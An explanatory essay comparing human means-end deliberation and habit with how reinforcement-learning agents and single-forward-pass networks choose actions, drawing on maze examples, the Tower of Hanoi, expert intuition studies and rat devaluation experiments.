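# Means-end reasoning in humans and goal-directed behaviour in agents that act in one forward pass

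## Choosing by foreseeing outcomes and choosing by a trained policy

Means-end reasoning is choosing an action by working out which available steps would bring about a wanted outcome. For example, a traveller who wants to be in Leeds by noon might find that only the 9:15 train arrives in time, and so set an alarm for eight. Goal-directed behaviour is a broader category. It occurs because it tends to bring about an outcome, though theorists of agency disagree about what else it requires. Psychologists contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of how much its outcome is currently valued.

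*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) illustrates the contrast with the trip home from work. Someone who has taken the same route many times can take it again quickly and automatically. But if their partner has asked them to buy toilet paper on the way, they have to recall the errand and use a mental map of the area to plan a different route that passes the shop.

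Reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, can train a neural network to play a video game. The network takes in the screen and returns a button press in a single pass from input to output. No programmer gave it a procedure for looking ahead. Training strengthened whatever raised the score, which is similar to how habits form, but the resulting choices tend to raise the score and so also resemble the pursuit of a goal.

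### The terms

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that interact in steps. At each step the agent receives a state (informally, whatever information it has about the environment) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as possible over the long run.

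An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Sutton and Barto allow this rule to be anything from a lookup table to a long search. In many recent agents, the policy is a neural network. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed when the agent is in use.

The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide to the field for philosophers, uses coffee to distinguish value from reward. Drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it is a step towards drinking the coffee. It has that value only for someone who will go on to brew the coffee, so value always depends on a policy for the steps that follow.

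A world model is a representation that predicts what would follow from an action in a given state. A full world model has a transition part, which predicts the next state, and a reward part, which predicts the reward.

### One maze, three ways to choose

Sutton and Barto use the example of a hypothetical rat in a small maze. The rat starts at a junction, S1. A left turn leads to junction S2 and a right turn to junction S3, and at each of those the rat turns left or right again into an end box. The boxes beyond S2 hold rewards of 0 (left) and 4 (right), and those beyond S3 hold 2 (left) and 3 (right). The rat therefore does best by turning left, then right.

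A rat with a world model can find the best run without leaving the start. It predicts where each path ends and what it would find there: a reward of 0 for left-left, 4 for left-right, 2 for right-left and 3 for right-right. It then compares the four rewards and turns left.

Another rat could make the same choice from stored action values. An action value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, here on the assumption that the rat chooses well afterwards. Over many runs the values settle at these numbers:

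| Junction | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 4 | 3 |
| S2 | 0 | 4 |
| S3 | 2 | 3 |

At S1 the rat compares 4 with 3 and turns left. At S2 it compares 0 with 4 and turns right. The table does not record that turning left at S1 leads to S2, or which box the 4 comes from.

A policy can also work without the values. Given state S1, a trained network might output a probability of 0.98 for left and 0.02 for right; given S2, it might output 0.03 and 0.97. The agent draws its action from those probabilities. None of these numbers represents a reward, and the designer wrote no step in which the agent compares outcomes.

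All three methods lead to the same box in a familiar maze, so an observer cannot tell from practised runs which one the rat uses. Their choices can differ after a reward changes. Suppose someone places the rat directly in the best box, where it finds a reward of 1 instead of 4. If the rat uses a world model, it corrects one entry, traces the paths again and goes right twice, for a reward of 3. If it uses stored values or a direct policy, it still turns left at S1, because visiting the box did not change the values or policy it uses there. It has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before its choice at S1 changes. Psychologists have based a test for habits on this logic.

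### How reward adjusts a policy

The network's probabilities have to come from somewhere. In a common design, described by Sutton and Barto, the network computes a preference $h(s,a,\theta)$ for each action, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters, and a formula turns the preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{h(s,a,\theta)}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b,\theta)}}$$

Equal preferences give equal probabilities, and a higher preference gives a higher one. A classic algorithm called REINFORCE then lets the agent finish a run and adjusts the parameters for each action it took:

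$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a \mid s,\theta)$$

Here $G$ is the total reward from that action to the end of the run, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the update. The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the probability of the action just taken. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

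In the simplest version of the maze agent, each preference is a separate parameter, all preferences start at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Suppose the agent happens to go left and then right, and receives 4. The update raises the preference for left at S1 by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and lowers the preference for right by the same amount. The probability of turning left at S1 rises from 0.50 to about 0.60, as does the probability of turning right at S2. A run that ends at the empty box changes nothing. A run from the same starting point that ends at the box worth 2 raises the probability of each of its turns to about 0.55, even though 2 is a poor result. To deal with this, designers often subtract a baseline from the return, such as an estimate of the typical return. With a baseline of 2.25, the average of the four boxes, the run that earned 2 would make its own turns slightly less likely. According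 to Sutton and Barto, a baseline leaves the average update unchanged but can make learning much faster.

While this agent still turns at random, turning left at S1 earns 2 on average (the mean of 0 and 4) and turning right earns 2.5, so the early updates on average make the wrong turn more likely. Left becomes the better choice only after the agent has learned to turn right at S2.

Each update uses the action taken, its probability and the reward that followed. It doesn't require a map of the maze or an estimate of where the other turn would have led. In a real network, the same parameters serve many states, so a change that helps in one state also alters the output in others. Over millions of updates, reward can therefore favour internal computations that work across many situations, and these might include looking ahead.

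### How an agent was trained and what it computes

"Model-free" describes how an agent was trained. The agent learned its values or its policy from experienced reward, without being given a world model or told to build one. The term does not specify what the trained network computes when it makes a choice.

The table of six numbers in the maze example is too small to hold a map, but a deep network can hold one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that in model-based reinforcement learning, the designers decide where the model sits and how the agent learns it, so they know it exists. Model-free algorithms contain no explicit model, yet researchers have reported internal representations that look like one. The paper cites Wijmans and colleagues (2023), who found evidence of neural "maps" in navigation agents. A map alone does not amount to planning,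 because a network could hold one and never use it to compare routes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides stronger evidence of planning in a puzzle-solving network, trained model-free, whose internal plans influence which actions it takes.

There is also a mismatch in the other direction, because a model-based agent can choose an action without consulting its model. Sutton and Barto distinguish two kinds of model-based planning, background planning and decision-time planning. In background planning, the agent uses a world model to generate simulated experience and improves its stored values or its policy with it. When it acts, it looks up the result, as the rat with the table does. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model in a new computation at each state it meets, and the output is one action for that state. Strong chess programs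 work this way and may look dozens of moves ahead.

So an agent's way of choosing can't be inferred from either label. Finding out whether a network looks ahead requires examining the network itself, or testing it in a situation where looking ahead would lead to different behaviour.

### What one forward pass covers

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. The phrase "in one forward pass", often used to describe how trained policies act, covers agents that can do very different amounts of computation before they act.

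A purely feedforward network makes a single pass for each action. It takes in the observation, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the action probabilities. Nothing carries over to the next step, and the network uses the same number of layers for hard decisions as for easy ones.

A recurrent network carries memory between steps, so its tenth action can depend on results it computed during the first nine. It can therefore start on a problem well before it has to commit to an action. If the environment allows it to wait, each idle step gives it more time to compute.

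A language model runs one pass for each token it writes, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It adds each new token to the text before running again. If it answers a question immediately, it produces the first token of its answer in one pass. If it first writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, it runs about a thousand passes before the answer begins, and each pass can use the tokens written in earlier ones.

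Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure these differences in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the operations in the longest chain of simple operations where each has to wait for the one before it, and they stop counting wherever the chain passes through something a person could read, such as a written token. Adding up $n$ numbers counts as roughly $\log_2 n$ operations, since a network can add pairs in parallel. A toy network with two hidden layers of four units has a depth of at most 9. The upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 language models range from 4,490 for the smallest model they analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

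Depth, the length of the longest chain of computation, also grows differently in the two architectures. For a transformer, the design behind most language models, it is roughly proportional to $L(\log T + \log D)$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens and $D$ the width of each layer. For a recurrent network it is roughly proportional to $(L + T)\log D$. A longer sequence therefore adds little depth to a transformer, but every extra token lengthens the chain in a recurrent network.

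Brown-Cohen and his co-authors infer from this that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing a lot of planning in a single pass. They rely on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, under which shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in the environments that reinforcement learning studies. This limit applies to planning problems that grow without bound, and it does not rule out short look-ahead. A network can evaluate many branches in parallel, and choosing the best of the maze's four boxes takes two rounds of pairwise comparison. A pass thousands of operations deep could easily include these steps. Whether a given network does this is an empirical question.

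*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) applies a slightly different version of the measure to models with public weights. Depth closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write out more reasoning. Newer designs make "one pass" harder to define. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times. A latent-reasoning model feeds its internal state back in as input without turning it into words, and its total depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of these steps. An agent of either kind could deliberate at length without writing any of it down.

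### The usual pairing, and the question

Sutton and Barto pair model-based algorithms with what psychologists call goal-directed control, and model-free algorithms with habitual control. They report that psychologists reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour controlled by knowledge of what goals are worth and of how actions lead to them. This is stricter than the broad definition of behaviour that occurs because it tends to bring about an outcome. Kool and colleagues, who trace the same pairing to a 2005 paper by Daw, Niv and Dayan, describe the trade-off between the two methods. A model-free agent retrieves stored values quickly, but has to relearn them through experience when the world changes. A model-based agent only has to correct the affected part of its world model, but every choice takes more time and effort.

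The pairing of model-free training with habitual choice fits the rat in the maze very well, but it is much less clear that it fits large networks. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a blog post that takes up Sutton and Barto's comparison, pointed to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, networks that play the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Both are model-free, yet they still seem fairly goal-directed. The commenter saw a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed cognition. The discussion also included a simpler example, an agent hard-coded to solve simple mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. It has no evident model of the maze, yet it seemed somewhat goal-directed to one participant.

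These reports describe how agents seem to an observer, who can be wrong about what produces the behaviour. They do show that "goal-directed" and "model-based" are not obviously the same property. Eight cases test whether the two go together, including people solving problems, rats pressing levers, networks that play games, language models that answer immediately, and a lookup table that plays perfectly. For each case, we ask whether the agent acts for the sake of a goal, and what evidence from its behaviour, training or internal computation could help us decide.

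## People working out the steps to a goal

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, describes deliberation as reasoning backwards from an end to something a person can do now. A doctor, for example, takes healing the patient as the end and deliberates only about how to achieve it. If several means would work, the doctor looks for the easiest and best one. If only one would, the doctor asks what would bring that about, and keeps going until reaching a step that can be taken immediately, which is where action begins.

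Aristotle compares deliberation to analysing a geometrical construction. A person gives up a plan if a step turns out to be impossible, for example because it needs money they can't get. People can't deliberate about everything, because they would never stop. They use perception, for example, to tell whether the thing in front of them is bread.

Much ordinary behaviour falls outside this account. Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice requires deliberation. He says the same of things people do on the spur of the moment. People who can write do not deliberate about how to form letters. People deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics, because their knowledge of navigation is less exact. So the better someone knows what to do, the less they deliberate. This makes skilled action a difficult case for any theory on which acting for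 a goal means working out how to reach it.

### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure that a computer could run. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, reviews their work, which culminated in a book in 1972. They describe a problem as a set of states, such as the possible arrangements of a puzzle, and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can use it. Means-ends analysis repeats three steps:

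1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the most important difference.
2. Find an operator that would reduce this difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it. If they don't, make meeting them a subgoal and go through the same steps for the subgoal.

Newell and Simon's everyday example is a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current situation and the goal is distance. A car reduces distance, but the car won't start without a new battery. The people at a repair shop have batteries but don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to tell them, and can do so by telephone. The chain ends in something the parent can do now, as it does with Aristotle's doctor.

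The Tower of Hanoi is a standard puzzle for studying this procedure. Three discs sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top. The solver has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Discs can also be placed on a spare peg, B.

The most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. Moving it to C would fix this, but the other two discs are on top of it. They can't wait on C, because the large disc couldn't then land there. The medium disc therefore has to go to B, and this becomes a subgoal. The small disc is on top of the medium one and has to get out of the way without blocking B, so it has to go to C. That move is legal, and the solver makes it. The remaining moves follow by the same reasoning:

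| Move | Disc | From and to | Goals set just before the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | A to C | large to C; medium to B; small to C |
| 2 | medium | A to B | none |
| 3 | small | C to B | small to B |
| 4 | large | A to C | none |
| 5 | small | B to A | medium to C; small to A |
| 6 | medium | B to C | none |
| 7 | small | A to C | small to C |

The three-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least seven moves to solve. With $n$ discs, the solver has to move a tower of $n-1$ discs out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller tower back on top of it, which takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. With four discs, the minimum is 15.

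Move 3 takes the small disc off the peg where it has to end up. A solver who only made moves that brought the arrangement closer to the goal would avoid this move. Anderson reports that people tend to avoid such detours. Means-ends analysis gives them a reason to make this one, because the small disc is blocking the peg that the large disc needs.

However, a perfect solution is weak evidence that the solver reasoned from ends to means, because the same seven moves follow from a rule that doesn't mention the goal. Under this rule, the solver moves the small disc one place along the cycle A, C, B, A on every odd-numbered move, and makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the small disc on every even-numbered move. In his 1975 analysis of the puzzle, Simon identified four classes of strategy, according to lecture notes by Goldwater, including simpler ones in which visible features of the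 arrangement trigger the next move.

What solvers say aloud and where they pause are better evidence. Anderson quotes a person working on a four-disc version, who reasoned that disc 4 had to go to the third post but disc 3 was in the way. Disc 3 therefore had to go to the second post, where disc 1 was in the way, so disc 1 had to move first. Anderson and a colleague also found that the time people take over a move is strongly correlated with the number of subgoals they have to set before it. In the three-disc puzzle, the longest pauses should then come before moves 1 and 5, where someone following the cycle rule has no reason to pause. If the experimenter asked for the tower on peg B instead, the solver who sets subgoals could work out a new sequence, while the one following the cycle rule would build the tower on C again unless they learned a different rule.

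Subgoals can also come from learned association, without step-by-step analysis or a list of operators and preconditions. In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, Cheng and Brown trained a neural network that takes in the current state and a distant goal and returns an intermediate state to aim for. Feeding that state back in as the new goal produces a nearer one, and after a few rounds the subgoal is close enough for a simple local policy to reach. They trained the network on points along paths recorded during random wandering, after removing the loops because returning to the same place is wasted effort. They also compared the network with people doing a treasure-hunting task in a brain scanner, and found similar patterns of activity in the network and in brain regions that include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This similarity is only suggestive,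 because different procedures can produce similar patterns.

### How far people look ahead

In a game against an opponent, a player rarely has a single final arrangement to work back from, so they have to search forwards. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves they look ahead.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how far ahead people look in a game played on a 4-by-9 board. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ possible unfinished positions, too many to memorise, but it is simple enough for a computer model to predict individual moves.

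Their model gives each position a rough score based on the patterns of pieces on the board. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, repeatedly extending the line that currently looks best for both players and dropping moves that score badly. It also ignores some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8% of moves exactly. The researchers compared it with 22 alternatives and found that its predictions depended on the tree search as well as on the scoring and the lapses. In a separate experiment with ten players, the squares the model considered matched fairly well with where the players looked (a correlation of 0.54). This is hard to explain if players only react to the current position.

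The researchers define planning depth as the number of moves, by both players, in the best line of the model's tree. They had 30 people play five sessions against computer opponents. Estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move by the end. The players also gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players did not get better at judging positions. Depth also rose by about one move over 100 games among 1,000 users of a mobile version, but these users started out worse at judging positions and improved at that too.

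The depth estimates of four to six moves are probably too high, since they exceed what players reported and what earlier studies found. The model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. Its predictions also become noisier further down each line, so only the next few moves form a concrete plan. The increase in depth with practice is better supported, because it appeared in several versions of the model.

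People also have to leave out most of the tree, and sometimes leave out the best part. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave people a task with six boxes on a screen and two buttons. From each box, each button led to a particular other box and a fixed gain or loss. On each trial, the person made two to eight choices in a row, trying to earn as much as possible. Eight choices allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, people had to commit to the whole sequence before the first move, so they had to work out the results in their heads.

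A few of the moves brought a large loss, which was 140 for one group of people, 100 for another and 70 for a third, with everything else the same. Starting from box 3 with three choices, for example, one route in the first group loses 140, then gains 140, and ends 20 down overall. Another route avoids the large loss and also ends 20 down, so a person who stops considering any route once it reaches the large loss gives up nothing. But when the loss is only 70, the route through it ends 50 up, and stopping there leaves the person 70 worse off.

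People in all three groups tended to stop searching at the large loss, including those who earned less by doing so. They could often find the profitable route in a short sequence, but missed the same route when it came later in a longer one. Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices. A model that searched the whole tree matched 77% of choices, and the best model matched 91%. In the best model, people sometimes stop searching at any point, and are more likely to stop right after a large loss. Huys and colleagues call this pruning Pavlovian, meaning that the prospect of something bad triggers it reflexively, whether or not it helps.

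The best model also included a learned attraction to certain boxes. Moving from box 6 to box 1 lost 20 but made a large gain possible afterwards, and people with at least two choices left made that move 90% of the time. With only one choice left, the gain was out of reach, and pressing the other button would have won 20. People still moved to box 1 on about 40% of these trials, because they had come to favour a box that usually led to something good. A habit model that learned from reward alone fitted the choices much worse than the planning models, so most of the behaviour depended on looking ahead. But automatic responses still influenced both which futures people considered and what they chose, even though the task was designed for deliberate planning.

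### Choosing without comparing options

Experts who have to act within seconds seem to rely on recognition far more than on search. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently, and asked how each officer had chosen what to do. At 127 of these points, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and taken the action that went with it. Officers compared options at only 18 points, and at the other 11 they had to devise a response to something unfamiliar. The officers estimated that they made 122 of the decisions in under a minute. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from an oil pumping station fire that burned for almost a week. The crews there had never dealt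 with a fire on that scale, and they usually made these decisions in groups.

In one case, an officer led a crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have. The house became very hot and strangely quiet, and the officer, with no idea what was going on, ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think the combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water didn't match any ordinary house fire the officer knew.

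The officers described these events from memory, sometimes years later, and people don't have direct access to their own reasoning. They rarely thought they had made decisions, and the interviewers often had to suggest what the alternatives might have been. The researchers also didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same interview the same way. But they always asked about deliberation first and looked for other explanations only when they found none, so any wish to please the interviewer should have led officers to report more comparisons.

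People can also foresee the result of an action without comparing it with other options. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the commanders usually thought of one option and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If they noticed a problem, they modified the plan, and if they couldn't fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible option. This is still means-ends reasoning because, although the commanders came up with the option through recognition, they would reject it if they expected it to lead to the wrong outcome.

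It is less clear how often commanders ran this test. In their 1988 report, Klein and colleagues write that officers usually saw at once what the situation called for and acted on it. In The MIT Press Reader's *When to Consult Your Intuition*, Klein says that a deliberate evaluation follows the first intuition and may include a mental simulation. The officer in the house fire may have had no time for a simulation. Yet the order to leave was plainly meant to protect the crew, which would be hard to explain if goal-directed action required deliberation.

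Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is accurate. Early in his career, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but his predictions proved almost worthless when compared with results from the training school. By contrast, experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman and Klein conclude that trustworthy intuition needs an environment with regular patterns and a chance to learn them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning depends on much the same conditions, so expert recognition is a closer human parallel to it than solving the Tower of Hanoi is.

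Researchers have argued for decades about how much strong chess players rely on recognition rather than looking ahead. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and can therefore find a good move without calculating every possibility. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* describes a top grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once. This left little time to think about each move, but the grandmaster played only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments. The paper treats this as evidence that recognition contributes more to strong play than looking ahead does.

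By contrast, when Campitelli and Gobet gave chess players complex positions to solve, the stronger players searched deeper and faster and considered more positions. On these measures, strong masters sometimes scored ten times higher than in earlier studies. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of positions, since players may recognise the best move in a familiar position but have to work it out in a complicated one.

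The grandmaster's steady results under time pressure don't establish that looking ahead matters little, because a player's results can stay the same when the amount of search changes. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play four-in-a-row with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, the players planned further ahead, but their results did not improve. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit.

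Recognition may also help people to search. In a memory test, better four-in-a-row players were better at reconstructing the board features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts take in these features more quickly, which lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead. Human players use both recognition and search, so a chess network that plays without search allows a cleaner test of how well recognition works by itself.

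### A network that learns when to imagine a path

If planning takes time, people also need a way to decide when it is worth doing. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, compared how people and a neural network make that decision. In their experiment, 94 people played an online game in a maze of 4 by 4 squares, where a player who left at one edge came back in at the opposite edge. Each episode lasted 20 seconds and had a new set of walls and a hidden reward. Once players found the reward, the game moved them to a random square, and they had to get back to it as many times as they could. Their pay depended on how many times they reached it, so every pause left them less time to earn.

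A response time includes the time taken to see the position and press a key, as well as to think. The researchers estimated how long each person needed for seeing and pressing from separate episodes in which the game showed the best path. They could then estimate how much of each response time was spent thinking. People thought for longer when they were further from the reward, and before the first step of each new route.

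The recurrent network had 100 units and was trained on eight million episodes. At every step it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of the episode, or simulate a path, which took 120. To simulate a path, it drew an action from its policy, predicted the result with a learned world model, and repeated this until the path reached the expected location of the reward or was eight actions long. At the next step, the network received the simulated path as input, along with a signal for whether the path had reached the reward. The designers built in the ability to simulate paths, but the network learned when to use it only through training.

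After training, the parameters stayed fixed, and the network imagined a path on about 30% of its steps. Like the human players, it spent more time on this when it was far from the reward and at the start of a route. The researchers also had the network follow the same routes as the people, and compared its probability of imagining a path at each point with how long the person had thought there. The average correlation was 0.19, which is well above chance but accounts for less than 4% of the variation in thinking times. Distance to the reward alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.27. After the researchers controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, which suggests that it reproduces the broad pattern of when people stop to think but only a little of the detail.

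The evidence that the imagined paths affect the network's choices is much stronger, because the researchers could interfere with the imagining. The network needed fewer steps to reach the reward when they made it imagine more paths before setting off, up to at least 15. Most of this benefit disappeared when they blocked the results of the imagined paths from reaching the network, so extra processing time alone doesn't explain it. The network became more likely to take a path's first step if that path reached the imagined goal, and less likely if it didn't. It also collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented it from imagining paths, or when they shuffled the timing of the imagined paths but kept their number the same.

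Jensen and colleagues suggest that brains do something similar through replay. While a rat stands still in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, can fire in sequences that trace out paths. The researchers reanalysed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a home location. The rat's next step matched the first step of a replayed path more often if that path reached home than if it didn't. There was no such difference when the rat was heading for a reward whose location it didn't know. These recordings can't show whether the replay changed the rat's choice, because the rat might have been about to go that way anyway. In people, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* that rapid replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning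 was more useful.

Kool and colleagues describe planning and habit as separate model-based and model-free systems that compete or cooperate, whereas this network uses one policy for both. It can choose an action in a single forward pass, or it can plan first by running the same trained policy several more times while a world model supplies the imagined results. These imagined paths adjust the policy's output before the network acts. The same agent can therefore react immediately near the reward and work out a route when the reward is far away.

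## Rats and people after a reward loses its value

Rats can't talk through their reasoning as people solving the Tower of Hanoi can. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. To find out which, psychologists make the food worthless to the rat and see whether it still presses the lever.

### The devaluation test

The standard procedure is outcome devaluation, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe in three stages:

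1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever and the experimenter counts its presses. Pressing no longer produces any food.

The food has to be absent in the last stage because otherwise the rat could learn from each unpleasant mouthful to press less. Without food, it can only combine what it already knows, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

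Rats also press less whenever food stops arriving, and a rat that has recently been ill might do less of everything. Adams and Dickinson controlled for both effects in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food earned by pressing and the control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less. Later tests, in which pressing earned food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion doesn't explain why the control rats kept pressing.

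In 1982, Adams found that rats pressed less for a devalued food after moderate training but carried on pressing after extended training. So the same movement can start as a goal-directed action and become a habit. Mice showed the same pattern in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, where only the briefly trained animals pressed less for the devalued reward.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form because a rat stops experiencing a connection between pressing more and getting more food, not because of the amount of training itself. Early in training, the rat experiences this connection because its rate of pressing varies. The reward schedule should therefore matter too. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so faster pressing brings more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a delay, so faster pressing brings little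 extra. De Wit and colleagues note that animals trained on interval schedules are less sensitive to devaluation. Long training alone doesn't always produce a habit. Rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* trained on a ratio schedule, and they still responded less for a devalued drink after at least 100 sessions.

### Changing what the action achieves

The companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the food's value alone and changes how much difference the action makes. Psychologists usually measure that difference as

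$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

Suppose a press produces food with probability 0.6, and food never arrives without a press. Then $\Delta P$, the probability of food after a press minus the probability without one, is 0.6. If the experimenter starts giving free food with probability 0.6 when the animal doesn't press, $\Delta P$ falls to zero. Pressing is now pointless, even though food follows a press as often as before. If the probability of free food rises to 0.9, $\Delta P$ becomes −0.3, and pressing makes food less likely. An animal that presses because of what pressing achieves should then stop, while one that presses out of habit should continue.

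Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food. The pigeon pecked at the stimulus even though it was now on an omission schedule, in which every peck cancelled the food. After many trials without food it stopped pecking, so the food returned, and it started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Heyes and Dickinson argue that a belief that pecking produced food can't explain the pecking, since the pigeon resumed only after not pecking had brought food.

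Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, cite studies of rats with damage to hippocampal structures. These rats still adjusted their behaviour when a reward was devalued, but no longer did so when the contingency between action and reward changed. So using knowledge of what an action causes and updating that knowledge seem to depend partly on different processes.

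### Belief and desire

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by what the animal believes and wants. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises them. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it in some sense wants the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson also require the two to interact rationally, as when an animal presses a lever because it wants food and believes pressing will produce it.

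Contingency degradation tests the belief and devaluation tests the desire, but a rat also needs the belief to pass the devaluation test. If it doesn't know which food the lever produces, an aversion to that food gives it no reason to stop pressing the lever.

Failing a test of goal-directed behaviour is weaker evidence than passing one. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. If the rats respond at the same rate, the researcher might conclude that they are acting out of habit. But earlier experiments showed that rats adjust to the change only if they have already tried the sugar solution and the food pellets while thirsty. If they haven't, making them thirsty doesn't change what they want, so responding at the same rate isn't evidence of habit.

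Allen and Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, and that these methods neglect the animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never assumed a single experiment could be decisive. They worried that people attribute purposes too easily, even to sunflowers that turn towards the light, so researchers need conditions under which they would give up the attribution. Evolution can also make an unthinking response look rational in an animal's normal environment. Only an environment in which the usual relations no longer hold can distinguish such a response from a rational one. The same reasoning applies to a trained network, since training also fits behaviour to the situations it covers.

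### A lever, a chain and four agents

Suppose that pressing a lever always produces a food worth 1.0, and pulling a chain always produces a different food worth 0.8. Four artificial agents have all learned to press the lever. Then the lever's food becomes worthless.

The model-based agent works out the value of each action from its possible outcomes:

$$Q(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $u(o)$ is what the outcome is worth now. The lever's value is 1 × 0 = 0 and the chain's is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the agent pulls the chain at its first opportunity. This assumes the agent has already updated what the food is worth, which the thirsty rats could do only by tasting the food.

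The model-free learner stores the values 1.0 and 0.8 and always takes the action with the higher value. After each action, it moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r - Q)$$

Three unrewarded presses lower the lever's value to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. The third press takes it below the chain's 0.8, so the learner pulls the chain on its fourth choice. In a real devaluation test, the chain would produce no food either, so one pull would lower its value to 0.72 and the learner would go back to the lever.

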